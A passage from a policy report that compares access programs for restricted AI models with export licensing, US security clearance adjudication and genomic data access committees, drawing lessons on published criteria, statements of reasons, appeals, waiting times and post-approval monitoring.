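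A company that applies to export a fermenter gets written reasons and 20 days to respond before a denial takes effect. Anthropic got neither before it had to withdraw two models, one of which the general public was using. A serious enough threat can justify acting first, but the department could still have given its reasons within days and set a date for reviewing the order. Anthropic could perhaps have appealed, since Part 756 does not list such letters among its exclusions. The appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter, and would not have automatically suspended the order.

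### What access programs could copy

Deadlines for each stage would help applicants most, because they show where an application is stuck. An AI company could promise an identity check within a day and a decision on the work within a week, and list the reasons it may pause these deadlines. It should also publish how many applications missed the deadline, including those still open. The rule that silence means no objection suits advisers, such as specialists or government departments that the company consults. Using it for the final decision would be dangerous, because someone planning misuse could get access just by applying when reviewers were busy.

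The four penetration testers would benefit from a warning before denial. If a reviewer couldn't find one of their two certificates in the issuer's directory, the reviewer could tell them and give them 20 days to send a corrected link. Anthropic lets them reapply instead, but that helps only if they know what to change.

A refusal notice can also reveal to a misuser which forged document needs improving. The bureau's rule takes this risk into account, as the bureau gives specific reasons only as far as national security permits. An AI company could likewise tell an applicant which document is missing but not explain how it detected a false one.

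The category "returned without action" is also worth copying for unfinished applications. A company that counts an unfinished form as a refusal makes its program look stricter than it is, and may leave an honest applicant with a refusal on record.

Export officials also do most of their checking after approval. In fiscal 2025 the bureau carried out 54 checks on foreign buyers before deciding on a licence and 1,786 after products had shipped. An AI company could similarly ask a sample of approved testers to show a client's permission for a recent job. That might catch someone who had lent their account to an impostor.

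Export licensing's exemptions for defensive work transfer only partly to AI access programs. An exporter that reports a flaw to the software's maker knows who will receive the report, but a model can't verify that a user who claims to be reporting a flaw will do so. The exporter also risks prosecution for ignoring signs of misuse, whereas a user who lies to a model may lose only an account. Exemptions are safest for tasks that help defenders much more than attackers, no matter who performs them, such as repairing a flaw in code the user supplies. Anthropic moved in this direction in September when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities.

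Nationality is a poor criterion for access programs to borrow. The US defence contractor who lent out his identity and clearance would have passed any citizenship check, and a blanket ban on foreign nationals shuts out defenders who pose no threat. A nationality rule is also hard to apply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that foreign employees might reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools that send requests to it. A company would have to trace every such connection as well as check its staff list.

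The 2015 proposal also shows the value of publishing rules in draft. Researchers could comment before the rule took effect, and the bureau learned from them that its wording might stop people from reporting bugs, which it had not intended. AI companies often change their access rules by updating a web page. They need to act quickly when a safeguard fails, but they could invite comments on other changes, such as a new list of accepted evidence. Even two weeks of comments could show them which defenders they had overlooked.

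## What can security clearance decisions teach access programs?

AI companies could easily copy two features of the US security clearance system. It publishes its criteria, including facts that count in an applicant's favour, and it gives applicants written reasons before a denial becomes final. Companies couldn't copy its access to government records or the criminal penalties for applicants who lie. They should also decide faster, since a contractor who needs a Top Secret clearance waits about eight months on average.

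A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information at one of three levels: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Applicants must normally be US citizens, and this kind of nationality rule works badly for AI models. Among citizens, though, officials judge each applicant's foreign ties individually.

### The thirteen guidelines

An employer has to sponsor the application for a job that requires access to classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of these investigations for the government. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

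Adjudicators at every federal agency use the same thirteen guidelines. The Security Executive Agent (2017), the official in charge of clearance policy, set them out in Directive 4, which took effect in June 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

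Each guideline explains a concern, then lists facts that could raise or mitigate it. Unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but less so if they followed a lost job or a medical emergency and the applicant acted responsibly. The adjudicator then considers all reliable information about the person, good and bad, which the directive calls the "whole-person concept". Misconduct matters less if it happened long ago or when the applicant was young, and the adjudicator also considers how likely it is to happen again.

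Adjudicators have options between plain approval and denial. They can approve someone with a warning that they may lose the clearance after another incident. For a more serious concern, they can recommend an exception if specific measures would control the risk.

If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security. By the earlier calculation, this rule makes sense if a spy would do far more damage than one more employee would do good. An agency can often hire somebody else, but a hospital whose only security specialist can't get a model has no substitute. The rule therefore suits the most dangerous biology models better than Anthropic's Defense Access.

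### A researcher with family abroad

Suppose a security researcher was born abroad and became a US citizen ten years ago. Her employer, a defence contractor, wants her to test military networks, which requires a Top Secret clearance. Every week she phones her parents, retired teachers who live in the country where she grew up. Her brother works there for a state-owned telephone company, and she owns a small share of the family's flat.

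Guideline B, on foreign influence, matters most here. It covers the risk that a foreign government could pressure her through her family, or that she might want to help her relatives at the expense of the United States. Contact with relatives abroad can disqualify her only if it creates a heightened risk, which depends partly on whether their country is known to target Americans for secrets. Her brother's job adds to the risk because the government there could threaten to take it away.

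The adjudicator would then go through the mitigating conditions:

- Casual and infrequent contact would count in her favour, but weekly calls to her parents are neither.
- Her parents' position helps, because two retired teachers are unlikely to force her to choose between their interests and those of the United States.
- A marriage, a home and a ten-year career in the United States may be deep enough ties for the adjudicator to expect her to put American interests first.
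- Her share of the flat is probably too small for anyone to use as leverage.

If she has kept her first citizenship, Guideline C also applies. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify her unless it conflicts with American interests or she tried to hide it. Deliberately leaving her brother's employer off the form could hurt her more than his job would, because the omission is a separate concern under the personal conduct guideline.

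If her family lived in a friendly country, she would probably get the clearance. If the country's intelligence service was known to recruit Americans through their relatives, her brother's job might leave a doubt, and the adjudicator would then have to deny her even though she had done nothing wrong.

### How a contractor contests a denial

The researcher has more rights than most applicants because she works for a contractor. The rules appear in eCFR's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* (1992), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of July 14, 2026, a contested case went through these steps:

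1. The government sends her a statement of reasons, which lists each allegation in as much detail as national security permits.
2. She has 20 days from receiving it to answer under oath. She must admit or deny each allegation, and ask for a hearing if she wants one. If she doesn't answer, the government can deny the clearance without going further.
3. A judge from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the case. She can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. If neither side wants a hearing, the judge decides from the documents.
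4. The judge issues a written decision with findings on the allegations.
5. The losing side has 15 days to appeal to DOHA's Appeal Board. The board looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence. It can uphold the decision, reverse it or return the case to a judge.
6. If the denial stands, she can't reapply until a year after the judge's decision. Her employer must then file again, and she must show that the circumstances have changed.

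A strong written answer from an applicant can end the case early, because the government's lawyer may withdraw the statement of reasons. Otherwise, the government needs only "substantial evidence" for the facts she disputes, a lower standard than the "more likely than not" usual in civil cases. She then has to persuade the judge that she should have the clearance. According to Jones's *DOHA Hearings*, a July 2026 guide on a jobs site, the judge cannot make witnesses attend, so a former supervisor could decline to speak for her.

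Jones described one software engineer's case that took 266 days from the statement of reasons to a denial. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. DOHA publishes no average, so it's unclear whether 266 days is typical. An applicant who eventually wins can recover lost earnings only by showing that the department was grossly negligent, and can't recover legal fees.

### Why contractors have hearings

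Contractors can get these hearings because of a case brought by William Greene, an engineer who lost his job after the government revoked his clearance. Officials had relied on statements from people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the President had authorised a process without cross-examination. DOHA's *Overview* explains that President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that created the hearings.

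The Court was more deferential in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a labourer who lost his job at a submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance. It held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not re-examine the merits of the denial, and wrote that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". As Jones points out, the ruling directly concerned only one board and one type of question, but judges have applied it more widely.

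In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a former Homeland Security employee who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination. The court relied on *Egan*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The following month, according to Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026), a government lawyer argued before another appeals court that judges could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even one made because of race or religion.

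Directive 4 forbids discrimination by race, religion or national origin but gives applicants no right they can enforce in court, so they depend heavily on hearings inside the government. People refused access by an AI company are in a similar position, because the company has published rules but often no outsider can enforce them.

### Evidence the applicant cannot see

The government may not want to reveal a classified record or an informant's name at a hearing. The contractor rules let a judge consider a classified record without the applicant seeing it if the department's General Counsel has found that the record appears relevant and that excluding it would substantially harm national security. Similar rules cover statements from confidential informants whom the applicant can't question.

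The applicant gets a summary of this evidence, as detailed as national security permits. The judge must take into account that the applicant could not challenge it properly. Only the Secretary of Defense or the head of another department can issue a final denial in such a case, after personally reviewing the record.

AI companies could similarly require a senior manager to approve any refusal that depends on evidence the applicant can't see. This would give reviewers a reason to rely, where possible, on evidence they can share.

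### Who has fewer rights

Military personnel and civilian employees don't get the same process as contractors, and some decisions about contractors fall outside the hearing rules.

| Case | Hearing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor denied a Secret or Top Secret clearance | Before a DOHA judge | The judge, or the Appeal Board if either side appeals |
| Service member or civilian defence employee | Before a DOHA judge, who only makes a recommendation | An appeals board in the person's own part of the department |
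| Contractor who loses an interim clearance during the investigation | None under the contractor rules | The clearance office |
| Contractor seeking access to specially protected intelligence | None under the contractor rules | The agency responsible for the information |

The second row comes from DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, but the department handled these cases differently for more than a year. In December 2024 it moved hearings for employees and service members from DOHA to DCSA, the agency that investigates applicants. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reported that employees and service members would get a hearing before the decision instead of after it, but could not call witnesses or question the government's.

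Earl Matthews, the top lawyer at the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), ended the arrangement on February 6, 2026. His *Legal Determination* (Department of War, 2026) relied on an executive order that requires a hearing before someone other than the investigating agency. He declared DCSA's decisions from these hearings void and sent the cases to DOHA for review. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that in May the Justice Department reached the same conclusion about Defense Department intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff.

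Hearing people before a decision was an improvement, but the department gave the job to an agency with a stake in defending its own investigations. An AI company can avoid this problem without creating a court by assigning any second review to someone who did not work on the first.

### Waiting times

The latest averages for defence contractors, from about September 2026, are much longer than the 90 days allowed for an export licence. ClearanceJobs reported them in days:

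| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. An AI company could have the same problem if it automated identity checks but had too few people to judge applicants' work.

These averages cover every case, whereas officials used to leave out the slowest tenth. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret under the older method, so the two figures don't show whether waits have grown. Leaving out the slowest tenth can lower the average considerably. In the spring quarter, DCSA's investigations for high-risk jobs averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance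 Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged more than 200 days.

In December 2025 GAO reported that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, mostly because agencies had used the wrong calculation method. As a result, much of the data that Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

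Delays also keep defenders from starting work. In September 2026, CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### Denials and appeals

There is less information about who gets denied. An old, undated ClearanceJobs article said that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals received 35,000 to 40,000 difficult cases a year and approved about 96% of them. In the other 4%, applicants received a statement of reasons, and about a tenth of those applicants never replied. The agencies have since reorganised, so these figures can't be used as a current denial rate.

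ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* reported in 2021 that most appeals at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) failed to get the applicant a clearance. DOHA publishes judges' decisions with private details removed, but it does not publish a reversal rate. DOHA's *Frequently Asked Questions Industrial Security Program* notes that cases settled earlier produce no written decision, so a count of the published decisions would miss applicants whose answers settled the case and those who gave up.

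The Department of Energy, which runs its own clearance hearings, makes results easier to follow. Its *Summary of Decisions* (2026) for one week in July lists two denials and one approval, with the guideline behind each. Two of the three cases concerned alcohol, and one was denied while the other was approved. AI companies could publish a similar list without naming applicants, and readers could learn how reviewers apply the criteria.

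### Do foreign ties lead to unequal treatment?

The foreign-influence guideline applies to everyone, but naturalised citizens are more likely to have parents or siblings abroad. In 2014, ClearanceJobs' *Top Issues DOHA Security Clearance Denials* said that foreign-influence cases had increased dramatically. It attributed the rise mainly to the number of foreign-born citizens working in support of American forces, many of whom still had close relatives in their home countries.

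The article was not a study, and it doesn't show that adjudicators treated these citizens more harshly than others with similar relatives. Testing that would require comparing denial rates and waiting times by country of birth among people with similar jobs and family ties. A rule could be unequal in practice even if every adjudicator applied it correctly, because a naturalised citizen may need to collect much more evidence to get the same clearance.

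AI companies should watch for the same problem. Under its earlier October rules, Anthropic considered whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over access, which is similar to the worry about the researcher's brother. If a company counts foreign relatives, staff or offices as a risk, it should also publish what can offset that risk and compare refusal rates between countries.

### Before and after approval

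Most people start work before the full investigation is finished. An agency can make a preliminary determination from the applicant's forms, fingerprints and a few especially useful records. These determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones in the spring quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimated that about 80% of workers could start this way, though many agencies had not supplied data.

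A preliminary determination lets someone begin a job, while an interim clearance gives temporary access to classified information. With either one, review delays cause fewer problems, and AI programs could similarly grant interim access to a lower tier. The government can also withdraw an interim clearance more easily than a final one, because contractors have no right to a hearing when they lose an interim clearance.

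Under reciprocity, one agency should accept a clearance that another has granted. Within the Defense Department, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took up to two days to authorise such transfers. Transfers between agencies are harder, and in July 2026 the Government Accountability Office was still calling for better computer systems to handle them. Federal agencies share guidelines for granting clearances, and AI companies would also need shared guidelines before they could accept a shared credential.

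People with security clearances used to go years between investigations. The government has largely replaced those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks and other information to alert officials to new problems. About 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled by September.

Someone has to resolve each alert. During the spring quarter, alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. These cases helped raise DCSA's total backlog from 98,000 investigations in January to over 152,000. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and that contractors have asked for figures on how long alerts take to resolve.

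AI companies can monitor what approved users do with the model, which is more relevant than court records. A sudden change in an account's activity could reveal that its owner has lent it to an impostor, which a record check might never do. But the government's backlog shows why companies should hire enough people to investigate alerts before adding more alerts.

### Using AI in background checks

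DCSA has started using AI to speed up its work. In June, an official said the AI makes many very small decisions and then passes them to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The headline's "months to hours" can't apply to the whole clearance process, because contractors still waited over six months on average in September.

Agencies also use a service called eVetting to decide simpler cases automatically. By the spring quarter, 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it, and the Performance Accountability Council said it let people start work weeks sooner.

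AI could also prevent simple mistakes. DCSA rejected 2.9% of cases that quarter for problems such as missing fingerprints or incomplete forms, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. An AI company could have a model check each application for missing documents before the applicant submits it. If the model made a mistake, the applicant would lose a few minutes. Letting the model refuse people on its own would be riskier, because it might wrongly flag an honest applicant who has had an unusual career.

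### What a private company could use

Anthropic's published criteria would be fairer to small firms if they listed mitigating factors. The four penetration testers could then qualify with one certificate and several strong client references, or have three months to replace a certified member who resigns. A firm that works mostly for police forces could also see what would offset any concern about its clients.

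Writing such a list takes some thought but little money. The factors should be hard to fake, such as a reference from a client whom the reviewer can find independently. The list would still leave room for judgement, so two reviewers might weigh the same references differently. Publishing examples of past decisions would help keep reviewers consistent.

A statement of reasons takes little extra work to write, because a reviewer who refuses someone should already know why. The government's version is useful because it separates the allegations. An AI company could likewise list each unmet criterion and let the applicant accept the finding, dispute it or send new evidence. A second reviewer could then read a short reply about, for example, one certificate instead of a whole new application.

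Full hearings would be harder to justify. Half-day hearings for all 517 people refused in the earlier example would take one reviewer about a year. A large AI company could afford that, but written evidence should settle most disputes about certificates, contracts and company records. DOHA's judges already decide some cases on documents alone.

A private company can't attach the same legal consequences to an applicant's answers as the government can. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals warn witnesses about it. Someone who lies to an AI company breaks its terms and may lose an account, but the company would have to persuade a prosecutor to take the matter further. The company also can't search intelligence files for links between an applicant and a foreign government.

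A company could accept an existing clearance as one piece of evidence, since the government has already done those checks. Requiring a clearance would be a poor policy, because most defenders outside the United States could never get one. A clearance also doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy, since the contractor who lent out his identity had one.

Companies should also avoid asking about applicants' drinking, debts and sex lives. Governments ask about these because they worry that a foreign intelligence service could use them to bribe or blackmail an official. The answers would reveal little about whether a volunteer who wants help repairing free software is likely to misuse the access, and the company would have to protect them from thieves.

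## What can research-data access committees teach access programs?

A data access committee decides which researchers may use sensitive data, such as genomes linked to health records. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, received about 47,200 requests in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025). The Commerce Department processed fewer export licence applications that year. The committees tell refused applicants what went wrong and let them fix it, and AI companies could easily do the same. Companies can learn less from them about spotting dangerous people, because the committees mostly protect the privacy and wishes of data donors and rarely face an applicant planning mass harm.

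### A request to dbGaP

Suppose an assistant professor who studies heart disease wants genomes that another team collected for a diabetes study. That team removed the donors' names and deposited the data in dbGaP, NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. Access is still restricted, partly because someone might work out who the donors are from their DNA. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, updated on March 27, 2026, and NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) describe the process:

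1. The professor creates a project online and chooses the datasets. Only permanent staff at the level of a professor or senior researcher can apply, but graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can use the data under her supervision.
2. She writes a research-use statement covering her objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits the limits on the data.
3. A signing official, who has authority to bind the university legally, confirms that she works there and meets the criteria, then co-signs the request. She can't be her own signing official, and NIH rejects requests from personal email addresses.
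4. The committee responsible for the dataset compares her statement with the limits that the donors' consent places on the data. It may also ask whether the research could harm a group, for example by stigmatising it. It then approves the request, rejects it or returns it for revision.
5. Approval lasts for up to 12 months. To renew it, she reports her progress, her publications and any breach of the terms. If she stops, she and the university must destroy their copies.

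The committee can approve the heart study if the donors agreed to any medical research, but it has to refuse if they agreed only to diabetes research, however valuable the study might be. A single study may include several groups of donors who agreed to different uses.

The committee gives a reason for each rejection. Common reasons are an unsuitable letter from the university's ethics board, a project that conflicts with the donors' consent, and personnel mistakes, such as applicants naming themselves as the signing official. The professor can correct a name in minutes, but she would have to change the project to resolve a conflict with the consent. She can also check online whether her request is waiting for the university or the committee.

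NIH's instructions tell applicants how to revise and resubmit a refused request, but don't mention an appeal. Resubmitting works well if the request was only missing a letter. It is less useful if the applicant thinks the committee misread the limits on the data's use, because the new request would go back to the same committee.

Signing officials could be useful to AI companies. A hospital's network administrator may have no published work, but the hospital can confirm what the administrator does and accept responsibility for it. The yearly report would also show whether an approved organisation had moved into different work. Both requirements add paperwork, so they suit higher access tiers better than basic ones.

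The European Genome-phenome Archive, another large store of genetic data, leaves access decisions to others. For example, the International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC) reviews applications for its own data, as ICGC's *Apply for Access to Controlled Data* explains. Its approval covers ICGC's controlled data in several repositories, including the archive, so researchers don't have to apply to each one.

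### Approval rates and waiting times

NIH's committees approved around 78% of requests in fiscal 2023. This rate probably understates the share of researchers who eventually get approved, because someone who corrects a mistake and resubmits may count as one refusal and one approval. AI companies would need to count applicants as well as applications to avoid the same problem.

There is less evidence about how committees reach their decisions. For *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024), Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 35 committee members around the world in 2022. About 42% said a review took a week or less, while 27% said it took four weeks or more. If those answers are typical, a researcher who applies to four independent committees has about a 72% chance that at least one will take four weeks or more. Some respondents belonged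 to a working group on review standards that three of the authors led, so they may have been more interested in procedure than most committee members.

Incomplete applications were the most common cause of delay, named by 71% of respondents, while 34% mentioned confirming the researcher's identity and credentials and 23% mentioned checking the institution. Committee work was not in the job description of 71% of respondents, which may also explain some of the delay.

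Researchers often wait much longer than these review times suggest. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reported in 2014 on 80 people who had obtained dbGaP data. The first time they applied, 37.5% waited less than three months from starting the application to receiving the data, and another 37.5% waited three to four months. BioData Catalyst, a platform that hosts NIH data, still warns new applicants in *Understanding Access* that approval often takes two to six months.

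Part of the difference comes from work outside the committee. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, a 2019 account from the University of California, Santa Cruz, described several levels of review inside the university, including by its lawyers. An AI company that measures the wait from when it receives a finished application would likewise leave out the weeks a hospital spends getting its lawyers to accept the terms.

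### Do committees decide consistently?

Committees use different voting rules. In the 2022 survey, 41% of respondents said their committee required a unanimous decision, 41% said a majority was enough, and 15% said the chair decided. A request that one member opposes could therefore fail at one committee and pass at another. In the same survey, 29% of respondents said disagreement among members about what the data terms allowed was a common cause of delay.

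These answers suggest inconsistency but don't measure it. A proper test would mean sending identical requests to several committees and comparing the results. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) points out that committees rarely publish their decisions, so outsiders can't make this comparison from existing records. An AI company could easily run a similar test by giving the same 50 applications to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers.

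NIH has since tried to make its repositories more consistent. Rules that NIH (2025) announced in September required them to use common procedures for access requests from November 1, 2025. These procedures standardize the minimum credentials and the contents of a research-use statement, which should at least stop one repository from rejecting a form that another would accept.

### Checking a researcher once

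Registered access reduces repeated checks. A repository confirms that someone is a genuine researcher, who can then use any dataset in the registered tier without a committee reviewing each project. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* proposed a digital card for this purpose in 2018. Committees would still have to approve access to much of the data, but the card would already show who was applying, so they could concentrate on the research.

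NIH's All of Us program, which collects genomes and health records from people across the United States, has a registered tier. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* reports that the program makes an agreement with the researcher's whole institution, so the university's lawyers don't have to negotiate again for every project.

A shared card would save the four penetration testers from having to prove separately to Anthropic and OpenAI that their firm exists. Each AI company could accept the card as proof of identity and still judge the firm's work for itself. But a thief could use the card at both AI companies, so they would need a quick way to cancel it.

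Registration alone is probably not enough for the most sensitive material. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed requiring controlled access for many kinds of human data, including health records and detailed protein measurements, unless donors had explicitly agreed to open sharing or the law allowed it. Under the proposal, a repository that only registered its users would not count as controlled access.

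### Letting software compare the terms

Software can do much of the committee's work if the donors' consent and the researcher's plan both use standard terms. The Data Use Ontology, an international vocabulary for this purpose, has 18 such terms. Five describe permitted uses, such as general research, medical research or research on a specific disease, and the other 13 add conditions.

The software checks whether the researcher's purpose falls within the permitted use. Medical research is a kind of general research, so a medical project matches a dataset open to general research. The professor's heart study would not match genomes restricted to diabetes research, so the software would advise the committee to refuse.

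*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) tested this approach on data from the Broad Institute, an American research centre. Standard terms could express 118 of 123 sets of limits on the data and all 52 research proposals, and the software's decisions matched the human committee's in every case. *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard* (Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues, 2023) found that the terms could also express 93% of the limits in dbGaP. Many of the rest named a broad area, such as ageing, instead of a disease.

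Perfect agreement with a committee can be weak evidence that the software works, because software that approved everything would match a committee that approved everything. A useful test therefore needs plenty of requests that people refused. The software also doesn't check whether the project description is true, so a researcher who lies about the purpose gets the same result as an honest one.

Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (2024) unanimously rejected full automation of access reviews. Some doubted that software could judge whether a project would offend or harm a community. A sensible compromise for an AI program would be to let software approve routine requests for a basic tier and send everything else to a reviewer.

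### Keeping the data in one place

A secure environment lets researchers analyse data without taking a copy away. All of Us requires them to work on its cloud platform, where automatic alerts can flag large transfers of data. The program also runs random audits, and researchers may not publish results about fewer than 20 participants. The CDC is stricter with genetic data from its national health survey. Researchers have to use a secure site, and the CDC won't release results that contain individual records or don't match the approved question.

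These controls can have gaps, and a rule against copying data is not enough if the system still lets users copy it. Digital Health Insights reported that auditors had recommended a control to stop All of Us users from downloading restricted data.

Gated AI models already resemble secure environments in that customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. But in genomics the raw data is sensitive, while an average across thousands of people is usually harmless. With a cyber model, the answer itself may be dangerous, for example if it contains a working exploit. Keeping the model on the provider's computers doesn't prevent that, so the provider has to control what leaves, either by checking answers or by offering products that return only a finished result, such as a patch.

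### The ban on countries of concern

In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A few requests had raised doubts about who was really applying. From April 4, 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) prohibited all access by institutions in those countries, including Hong Kong and Macau.

The second step also ended existing work. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was stopping any remaining projects in the six countries (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The closed databases covered subjects such as cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (University of Marburg, 2025) reported that projects elsewhere also had to stop if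 they included collaborators in those countries. Specialists in genetics and cancer told Yicai, a Chinese news outlet, that important international projects would suffer.

The number of lost approvals is easier to estimate than the security benefit. Researchers in the six countries, nearly all of them in China, made about 7% of requests in fiscal 2023, and committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests, which comes to roughly 2,600 approvals a year. NIH had confirmed 40 violations of its data-sharing policy between July 2018 and May 2024, and officials said none involved these countries.

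That record doesn't prove that the earlier approvals were safe. NIH found violations through yearly reports, confessions and whistleblowers, and it did not routinely inspect users' security. These methods could miss misuse by a foreign intelligence service, which would not report itself. The health department's inspector general had also found, in *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, that NIH did not consider the risk posed by foreign lead researchers when it granted access.

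NIH said one reason for the 2024 policy was that reviewing more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries took too much labour. AI companies may be tempted to adopt a similar policy for countries whose business registers are hard to search.

The 2025 rule is at least easier to apply than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because it depends on where an institution is rather than on each user's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply for access.

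### Europe's route to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The research must study "systemic risks", such as effects on elections or children. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator judges the application, so the company does not choose who gets its data.

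Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they can protect the data and need it for research on these risks, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Approval covers only the research described in the application. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that a researcher counts as "vetted" once a coordinator accepts the application and sends the platform a formal request on the researcher's behalf.

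The European Commission filled in the procedure with a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, in 2025:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to the one in the researcher's own country, which forwards the application.
2. The coordinator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" or tell the researcher why it won't.
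3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
4. The coordinator decides on the objection within 15 days. If the platform still disagrees, the delegated act provides for mediation.

The platform can suggest how to provide the data, for instance through a secure environment, but the coordinator decides. According to Mondaq, the Irish coordinator can also withdraw access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

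In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Nearly four months later, on February 19, 2026, they received a rejection from the Irish coordinator, which is responsible for TikTok. Two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and their security plans followed standards that had worked in grant applications. The case suggests that experience with similar forms is not enough to get approval, though one case can't show how often coordinators refuse.

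On May 19, almost seven months after the portal opened, officials met the platforms to help launch the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Eighty working days is about 112 calendar days, longer than the 90 allowed for an export licence.

The platform's limited right to object is a more useful example for access programs than the timetable. An AI company could still protect a dangerous model if it had to justify a refusal on one of a few published grounds and suggest an alternative, such as a lower tier or a product that doesn't expose the model's raw answers. The applicant would then know what the company was worried about.

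Article 40 will also apply directly to an AI company, OpenAI. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data about systemic risks from the service, but this won't give them access to the company's restricted cyber or biology models.

### Consent and harmful intent

Genomic data donors have already said which uses they accept, so a committee can compare each application with the donors' consent, and two careful members should often agree. AI reviewers usually lack this advantage because nobody has written a similar statement for a general-purpose model. They have to decide which uses are acceptable as well as whether the applicant's use is one of them.

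Penetration testing is an exception. The owner of a computer system can consent to an attack on it, just as a donor can consent to research. The four testers could submit a standard form, signed by the client, that lists the systems, dates and methods allowed. Software could compare the form with their planned work, and a reviewer could confirm it with the client. This would be better evidence than a general promise that they have permission, but it would do little for someone analysing malware, because malware has no owner who can sensibly give consent.

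Committees are poorly prepared for an applicant who lies about their purpose. Of NIH's 40 confirmed violations, 10 were failures to credit the database in a publication, seven were research outside the approved request, and seven were security breaches such as a compromised server. These are mistakes and shortcuts by real researchers. A person planning to make a pathogen could write a convincing research statement, and a committee that only compared the statement with the consent terms would approve the request.

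Data-access committees also risk less harm from a bad approval. Exposing a donor's genome can lead to discrimination or embarrassment, and the donor can't change it afterwards, but misuse of a company's strongest biology model could help start an epidemic. By the earlier calculation, committees can therefore accept a higher chance of misuse than a company offering such a model. The committees' methods fit basic tiers such as Anthropic's Defense Access, where the model's safeguards still block the most dangerous requests.

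AI companies have more control after approval than NIH does. Once a researcher has downloaded a dataset, NIH depends on the researcher and their university to delete it. An AI company can cut off an account's access to a model within minutes, but it can't take back an exploit or a protein design the user has already received.

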